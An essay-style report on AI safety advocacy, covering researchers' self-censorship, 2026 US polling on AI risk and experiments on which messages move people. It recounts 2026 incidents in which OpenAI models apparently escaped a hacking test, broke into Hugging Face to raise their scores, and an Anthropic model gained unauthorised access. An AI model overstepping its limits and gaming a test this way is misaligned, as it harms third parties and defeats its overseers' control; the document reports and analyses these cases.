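In the interview series *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 experts described the mistakes they thought the AI safety movement had made. There was no consensus. Nine complained of too much abstract theory and eight of insularity, while three said the movement had underrated public support and policy. Because the questions were open-ended, some of the other 14 may have agreed with those three without raising the point themselves. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, suspected that people in the field unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

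One reader of the interviews argued that the early focus on research may have been correct. The reader put the early rationalists' political aptitude at perhaps 1.5 standard deviations below average, and thought they would probably have failed at policy and might have caused more accidents like the founding of OpenAI. The figure is a joke or close to it, but comparative advantage is one of the better reasons a mathematician can give for sticking to research. It is a less convincing reason for the field not to recruit people who are good at politics.

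Grantmakers have similar tastes. Segerie complains that "there is no h-index for minds changed", referring to the standard measure of how often other scientists cite a researcher's papers. He says grantmakers look for novelty and treat a second group with the same message as redundant, although officials rarely change their minds until they have heard something from several people. Senior colleagues have told him that an institution was "already covered" when, he later found, one person had given one talk there in 2023. He found the results of Green-Lowe's organisation impressive and doesn't know why it lost its funding, though he allows that the reasons may have been good.

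Green-Lowe compares governance researchers to surveyors on a building site, where a full-time surveyor makes sense with a thousand builders but is hard to justify with only two. The analogy assumes that somebody already knows what to build. Funders can also answer that bad research wastes money, whereas bad advocacy can do damage, for example by making AI safety a partisan cause. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan, but this is a weak reply because it could become more so. He would like at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three.

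### What employees can say

Many safety researchers work for frontier developers, and some have signed contracts that limit what they may say about a former employer, in a few cases for life. Pay can also discourage them from speaking. The reader who defended the early focus on research wrote that a researcher who gave up her shares in an AI company to avoid a conflict of interest might lose 85 percent of her wealth. The same reader recalled, from hearsay, that every academic at one international dialogue on AI safety signed the joint statement and nobody with a purely corporate affiliation did.

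Ngo looked for public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano had made while working there, and found only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo considers this reticence normal in an employee but not in a leader of a movement, because outsiders took Christiano's presence as a sign that OpenAI's strategy was sound.

The 1,200 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 show that staff can speak in public. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed what the letter asked for, so it is weak evidence that staff can contradict their employer. Jacob Coxon, who did contradict his employer, resigned from Anthropic.

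### Many AI researchers worry about other things

The simplest explanation for researchers' silence is that extinction is not the main worry of most people who study AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. The team asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

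| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

An answer could count under more than one heading, so the share who mentioned either existential risk or alignment and control is between 4.0 and 7.4 percent. Respondents in universities and industry mentioned existential risk at about the same rate.

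Karanam reasonably concludes that most AI researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. But the 96.6 percent who did not name existential risk as their main worry may include many who take it seriously. A researcher who sees a one in ten chance of human extinction might still worry most about criminals who use AI today. The survey does help explain why speaking up is uncomfortable. More of these researchers named hype as their main worry than existential risk, and some of them would probably regard a campaign about loss of control as more hype.

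Nobody appears to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they should address the public or politicians, so it is unclear how many worried researchers stay silent on principle and how many have never thought of speaking.

### Self-censorship

Some people who do speak to governments leave out the danger that worries them most. Segerie describes how about ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviors of AI. Their submission referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. The drafters meant it to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. Segerie's think tank, CeSIA, hesitated for two weeks and asked the others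 to name the risks, then refused to sign and sent its own submission.

He calls the drafters thoughtful people making a defensible bet, and CeSIA has made similar bets. It removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now regrets. Green-Lowe found the same caution when he counted researchers and advocates. He did not publish the names behind his figures because some of the organisations present themselves as mainstream think tanks that cover many subjects. He thinks presenting themselves this way defeats its own purpose, because politicians who believe it have no reason to call these organisations when an AI emergency comes, and those who see through it have no reason to trust them.

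Segerie also sees self-censorship in the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, but this evidence is weaker. When he searched for exact words, "cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader had an AI model check every submission by meaning instead, and it found 108 (7 percent) that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then reread the most relevant ones with another model and found about nine, under 1 percent of the total, that discussed extinction or a comparable disaster. But most of the organisations that wrote to the UN may never have believed in such a disaster, in which case they were not censoring themselves. The joint letter is better evidence because the people who wrote it had already signed a public warning.

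Leaving out the main worry can also mislead the people it is meant to reassure. Another commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* worried that some speakers emphasise bioweapons made with AI because the subject sounds respectable, even when they think a takeover by AI systems is more likely. Officials who take such advice may write rules for the wrong danger. Some groups invite somebody else to state the main worry for them. Segerie admires AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside the international AI summits, for making policymakers listen to a talk by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999 percent.

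### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Speaking frankly has become less risky for researchers. MIRI had already shifted from research to public outreach, and its leaders' book, the superintelligence statement and the alarm over Mythos gave cautious researchers something to cite. AI safety leaders surveyed by the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. Segerie sees more and more people with technical backgrounds moving to advocacy groups, where he says they often do well if they work alongside someone who knows how institutions operate. The leaders surveyed are not typical of AI researchers, however, and Segerie says funding and jobs do not yet reflect their priorities.

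Some of the remaining disagreement is about which researchers should do advocacy. One reader of Segerie's essay doubted that known safety measures would be enough, which is a reason to keep doing research, but still thought a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move into advocacy if they had some talent for it. Others object to the kind of engagement being proposed. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement at all. Ngo no longer worries about offending AI companies, but he doesn't trust the alignment community with more power to steer the AI race, since it helped start that race. He wants alignment researchers to begin with an honest public conversation about their part in it.

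## What the public thinks about AI risk, and what incidents change

Most Americans already share some of the worries that researchers have begun to voice in public. In polls from autumn 2026, large majorities wanted AI to develop more slowly and somebody other than the companies to set the safety standards. Yet few voters counted AI among their main concerns in a poll that spring. Two incidents in 2026, in which AI models did things their developers had not authorised, give some idea of whether a scare can change opinion or policy.

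### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to agree, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The 38 percent figure is probably a better guide to how many people find the prospect frightening.

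In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 percent were opposed. Few political questions produce so much agreement, but the only drawback included in this one was slower development, which most respondents didn't regard as a drawback. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and another 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

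The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too quick, as did 54 percent of Republicans. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, the main reason politicians give for not slowing down.

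The public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, which is the fear alignment researchers tend to have. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A voter may fear for human survival because she expects terrorists to build a virus with an AI system that obeys them perfectly, a danger that alignment would do little to reduce. But CBS found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many evidently have both fears.

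Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more.

### How highly people rank AI

A poll reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) suggests that AI is a low priority even for most voters who think it likely to cause human extinction. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. The 25 percent in the title are those who thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

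These figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both expect extinction and rank AI high, though rounding makes this estimate rough. Most of the 6 percent who rank AI high are therefore probably thinking of something else, such as jobs or data centers. Campaigners are likely to misjudge their audience if they assume that voters who care about AI also care about extinction.

It is a little unfair to say that voters "don't care", though, because a voter allowed to name only two issues can care a good deal about a third. She may also see no point in basing her vote on AI if she trusts neither party to deal with it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, brought up the film *Terminator* with little or no prompting and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main concern was that self-driving trucks would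 take his job. Many people share that worry. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected advances in AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Seismic's June 2025 survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland found the same gap between concern and salience. Only 31 percent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average about its effects. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people who already feel the system does not work for them see AI as one more part of that system. If they are right, AI may influence elections mostly through arguments about wages or electricity bills, and polls that list "AI" as a separate issue will understate its importance.

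Sources disagree on whether concern about loss of control has been falling. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60 percent in various polls, while a later essay says Seismic found a fall from 67 to 36 percent. The steady figure is more believable. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, and one round of interviews cannot show a fall. A drop to 36 percent would also be hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's finding, 15 months later, that 73 percent were concerned about human survival. The 67 and 36 percent figures may come from different questions. But "steady" is also imprecise, since Trippenbach and colleagues were comparing polls by different organisations, and they mention other polls that suggest some decline in concern about AI's harms.

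People outside the United States also fear losing control of AI. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on an international poll by Public First, which found that job losses, misuse and the loss of human control over advanced AI were among the most common concerns. Many respondents said scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety. The poll also found a growing gap between countries, so the American figures may be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

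### The incidents of 2026

A warning shot is a visible incident, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people a danger is real. One candidate involved Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a copy deployed inside the company had gained unauthorised access. The company found out after the model emailed an Anthropic researcher.

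The second incident was more serious. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, one of them more capable than any it had released. To cheat on the test, the models got out of the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, where they found information that improved their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done it.

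Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but that observers called the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The term is slightly generous, since OpenAI did eventually notice and intervene, but the models had attacked a stranger's computers over a weekend without anyone telling them to. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one.

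### Whether the breach changed opinion

Several pollsters asked similar questions before and after the breach. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that can be compared with AP-NORC's from September. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the March result. On regulation, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done too little. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) covers an August survey on whether regulation should be strict.

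The last comparison comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory asks 300 Americans to list the three events they think most likely to "cause human extinction within the next 100 years", and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. The question does not mention AI, so people cannot simply agree with a suggestion.

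| View | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 63% (February) | 64% (September) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Government has done too little (before); regulation should be strict (after) | 65% (February–March) | 59% (August) |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 24% (December 2025) | 34% (summer 2026) |

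Only Quinnipiac and the Existential Risk Observatory asked the same question both times. Pew let people say they were not sure about the pace of AI, and 16 percent did. Of the rest, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65 percent of AP-NORC's respondents. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), the figure was 71 percent. None of this suggests that the breach made people more eager to slow AI down, although differences between pollsters could hide a small change.

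In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before either incident came to light, and then stayed roughly the same. The question may be badly suited to detecting the effect of the breach, since the breach changed hardly anybody's daily life.

The Existential Risk Observatory's question is better suited, and its figure rose from 24 to 34 percent. It had been 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023 and 15 percent a year after that. With 300 people in each survey, chance would rarely produce a 10-point jump, and the true increase was probably between 3 and 17 points. The group calls the method rough and says some participants did not take the questions seriously. It recruits them through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and they may follow technology news more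 closely than most people. The author suspects that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" caused the rise, but describes this as a personal feeling. The alarm over Mythos also occurred between the 24 and 34 percent results, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the breach.

Attitudes may have changed more within the parties than overall. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but worry about AI seems to be becoming partisan. Rutgers also found that the share of people angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

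The public may not have thought about the breach for long. Bode observes in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* that press coverage became calmer after about a week, once journalists had time to examine the event. One BBC report quoted security experts who found the agents' behavior clumsy and inefficient. The Argument's poll on salience took place seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so it doesn't show whether more voters now rank AI high.

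### When a warning shot changes politics

Officials can respond to an incident without waiting for the public. In June 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the government had to use export control laws because the country had no AI-specific safety laws. At the government's request, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the breach.

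The administration could act quickly and without Congress because hacking was already a national security issue and an existing law was suitable. It also did not need to accept anything new about AI, since officials have worried for decades about foreigners getting hold of dangerous technology. This fits Segerie's view that shocks have a narrow effect unless somebody has prepared officials to interpret them more broadly. In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order that let companies choose whether the government would review their new models.

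Within a day of the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. They almost certainly began writing it before the breach, so the breach probably gave them an occasion for something they already wanted to do. This fits Friedman's remark that a crisis favours whoever has a plan ready, although the bill is still far from becoming law. In mid-September, Garekar found congressional leaders saying that something should be done, but saw "no firm plans or the will to regulate".

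An incident can change politics only if people hear about it, and no one was required to disclose this breach. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose only those safety incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. A warning shot, by definition, falls short of catastrophe, so these laws won't cover many of the incidents that might persuade people to prevent one. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the breach looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The public therefore learns about warning shots largely when companies choose to disclose them. Anthropic's lunchtime email is also public because Anthropic disclosed it.

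On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in an essay that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called on companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, with help from democratic governments and eventually an understanding with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

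Trump rejected the idea the next day. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unspecified "negative forces" for raising the subject. On 14 September he called the danger a hoax in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that holding an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China.

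The critics disagreed about why anyone in the industry would ask for regulation. Trump said that strong rules would bankrupt the companies, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected the executives of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. The same executives can't expect regulation both to ruin their companies and to protect them, though it could ruin some companies and protect others. If anything, Trump's point suggests that they were sincere, since executives have little reason to invent a danger if the resulting rules would bankrupt their companies.

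Sacks also made a better argument, that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei answered that one company acting alone would not be enough, because its competitors would continue. But companies can do some things alone, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work whether or not others did. Sacks also noted that the companies could face huge claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, which gives them a selfish reason to slow down but does not make the danger any less real.

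Public opinion gave Trump little reason to change his mind. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, but a president can ignore disapproval on an issue that decides few votes. Only a slim majority of Republicans, 54 percent, thought AI was developing too fast. The international part of Amodei's plan was also less popular than the slowdown. When Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent preferred that it act independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently.

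No one died in the break-in at a company that hosts AI models, unlike in the chatbot suicides that led people to search for "AI regulation" in 2025. Parents can easily imagine losing a child that way, but the break-in is much harder to relate to. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect the suicides to affect people more, because people respond most to dangers they can connect with their own lives. A worse incident might persuade more people, but anyone trying to prevent one would be uncomfortable with a plan that relies on it.

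### Whether hype misdirects regulators

A warning shot may prompt the wrong action. Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that this was happening within days of the breach, and notes that people described it in quite different ways. The head of Hugging Face found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done it by themselves. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against existential risk from AI, took it as proof of the threat from superintelligence and repeated his call for an international ban. Many security experts thought it showed bad engineering, and one called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

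Klonick mostly sides with the engineers. She says OpenAI described its own negligence as if it were evidence of its models' brilliance. In her view, this made the apology work as an advertisement shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public, though she does not think OpenAI staged the breach. She objects to what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that helps promote an industry's products by accepting its grandest claims about them. She includes the extinction warnings signed by AI executives.

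Her practical worry is that people will choose a remedy to fit the story. If they see the problem as a machine that is too powerful, the obvious answer is a kill switch. But the government had already kept models off the market in June without one. A kill switch would also do little about a company that lowers its own safeguards, runs a risky test and harms a third party with no outside oversight. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, liability for harm to others, and security standards for internal tests. Like Dean Ball, she expects bad rules to persist, and she cites website cookie notices, which almost everyone clicks away and nobody has managed to abolish.

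She is persuasive about the remedies, and many people who fear extinction want the same ones. For years, alignment researchers have proposed technical safety measures such as incident reports, outside audits and better testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would carry fines of up to $20 million a day, overlaps with her agenda because it would require companies to report incidents.

Her diagnosis is less convincing. She concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", but weak containment does not explain why they then broke into another company, which nobody had asked them to do. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth doubted that any company could patch every gap that a creative AI system might find. Better containment is still worth having, but it would not align the models' goals with their developers'. Outsiders also knew too little in July to be confident about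 how to divide the blame between the engineers and the models. Several experts told Booth that OpenAI had released too few details for them to judge how severe the incident was.

Klonick's agenda has a political advantage over Miotti's. People need only believe that AI companies are ordinary firms that sometimes cut corners to support it. The autumn polls suggest that most Americans already believe something like that. Three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86 percent want independent safety standards.

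## Which messages change minds and prompt action

People can want independent safety standards for AI companies without ever writing to a politician about them. Campaigners and academics have therefore tested framing, which is the choice of what aspect of a problem to put first, such as jobs, children or extinction. Their results seem to conflict, because messages about extinction make people more worried about it but tend to rank last when researchers ask what would get people to act.

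### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of the 2023 extinction warnings often said the warnings would distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

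Participants read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three topics: extinction, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for all three topics. Everyone then answered questions about various outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

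The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment they rose slightly. Whatever people had read, they thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and the larger third experiment showed nothing similar. A headline about extinction therefore probably does not make readers care less about biased algorithms. But the critics were also worried about politicians and newspapers, which have limited time and space, whereas somebody filling in a survey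 can give every danger a high score. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The article does not name a funder.

An hour-long event can also change minds, at least among people who chose to come. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares, MIRI's president, talked for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

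Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent, a move of only one range among the seven they could choose from. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

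The survey had no comparison group, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of 50 percent before the talk, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, though the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report more fear afterwards. They mention no grant for the survey, but one of them gave the talk it evaluated.

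### What people say would move them

Neither of these results shows that anyone would do anything about AI. The Seismic Foundation and Blue State, a campaign agency, tried to get closer to measuring action in October 2025 by asking 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling, which stopped people from saying that everything is important.

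Trippenbach and colleagues report that messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, all three of which performed consistently well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

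This method only ranks messages against one another. Everyone saw more than one message, so the test cannot show that the winner would make anyone act or that the loser would have no effect. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. One mental health message, about a chatbot that seemed a good therapist until the user began to doubt reality, scored so low that removing it raised the theme's average to zero. A couple of poorly written sentences could have lowered the average for extinction in the same way. Seismic, which presumably paid for the test, works to raise public concern about AI, so its staff were choosing their own strategy as well as doing research.

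The jobs messages were successful, but people in focus groups rarely connected losing work with politics, even though they cared deeply about it. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with these views could pick the jobs message every time without ever contacting a representative.

People may also be poor judges of what would motivate them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment that three researchers ran with Extinction Rebellion, the British climate protest group, on more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The messages people said would motivate them were not the ones that worked.

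### From intention to signature

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The trial then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

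*How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), by the group's director, had proposed measuring both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The top harm scored exactly 100 points, which suggests that the index scaled the harms against one another. If so, the order of the harms is more informative than the distances between them. Extinction's score of 14 would not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act, or that extinction was a seventh as effective as the environment. For example, if 30 percent of those who read about the environment signed a petition and 24 percent of those who read about extinction did, rescaling could turn that gap of six points into one of 86.

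Nadel had sought up to $52,747 for the work on the crowdfunding site Manifund, where nobody had pledged anything two weeks before the deadline. The money may have come from the group's other donors, who had given about $240,000 over the previous year and included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund. Because one of these donors is a climate funder, it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the environmental result. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) provides some independent support. In its experiment on 2,142 Americans, a negative account of AI's environmental effects raised support for regulating AI, more or less regardless of who delivered the message.

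Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. But the researchers varied the harm they presented to people, not the emotion people felt, so anger may just be more common among people who were ready to act anyway. The finding also agrees with the group's earlier view, given in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), that grievance is the first ingredient of a movement.

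Other research on anger is mixed. In *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, climate activists who expected repression were more willing to act if it made them angry, while fear made them less willing to take disruptive action. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn’t always inspire people to sign* reports that outrage helps petitions spread but doesn't reliably get people to sign them. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches to climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans. Positive messages drove collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

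A message about AI can change what people say they want without making them more willing to act. The clearest example is a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed some of them a statement by an invented politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Of those who read none, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The gloomy statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing.

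Almost 43 percent of all respondents said they intended to sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3 percent did. The polling company had made the researchers put the link at the end of the survey, which must have lost some signatures, and a more convenient link may be one reason Social Change Lab got so many more. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose a balanced petition and 36 percent a pessimistic one. The researchers could not trace signatures back to the statements, so the gloomy statement may have prompted some extra action that the question about intentions missed.

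Battiston's team surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later and found that the effect on their policy preferences had disappeared. Donald Trump's election win and the fall of the German government in the meantime may have distracted them, but a campaign's audience will be distracted by events too. The Province of Bolzano in Italy funded the research, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays Battiston's salary.

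### Why extinction is hard to sell

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations from psychology. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they play down the message and hold on to their existing beliefs, a reaction psychologists call terror management. People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they know they tend to, which makes a story about AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so it lacks the link to everyday life that the chatbot suicides had, and people who have seen one in a film may think of it as fiction, like a superhero story. Real cases have a further advantage because people tend to judge a danger more likely when an example comes easily to mind.

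Evidence from other fields supports all of these effects, but Seismic's test did not check which of them, if any, made the extinction messages fail. Fear of death seems the least convincing explanation, since the stories that interested the public most were about the deaths of children. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction also spread very widely in September 2026, so many people were evidently willing to look at a message about their own deaths, whether or not they acted on it. Fortune (2026) partly attributes the unusual response to support from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

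In March 2024, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether people worry more about AI when told how soon it could change their lives. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date. Participants then estimated when AI would take their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

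The forecasts had little effect. Worry rose modestly across the three groups combined, but only the forecast with the most distant date, 2060, raised it significantly on its own, perhaps because people found that date more credible. Support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. The experiment was about jobs, not extinction, and in early 2024 a claim that AI would replace nurses within two years may have sounded like a sales pitch. The university's account does not name a funder.

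Social Change Lab found, by contrast, that people were more willing to act on current harms than on later ones. Both results can be true, because a 2024 forecast for 2026 was about something that had not yet happened, whereas a data center beside a town is already using its electricity.

Vividness may matter as much as timing. The post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story had an identifiable victim, killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. A catastrophe can evidently hold people's attention if it has an identifiable victim. This makes Seismic's result harder to interpret, because its messages about jobs and children differed in topic from its messages about extinction and were also more concrete.

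In the summer of 2026, a real incident provided a concrete example of AI danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The late July script cited the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By August, Engagious had replaced the executives with a plain account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

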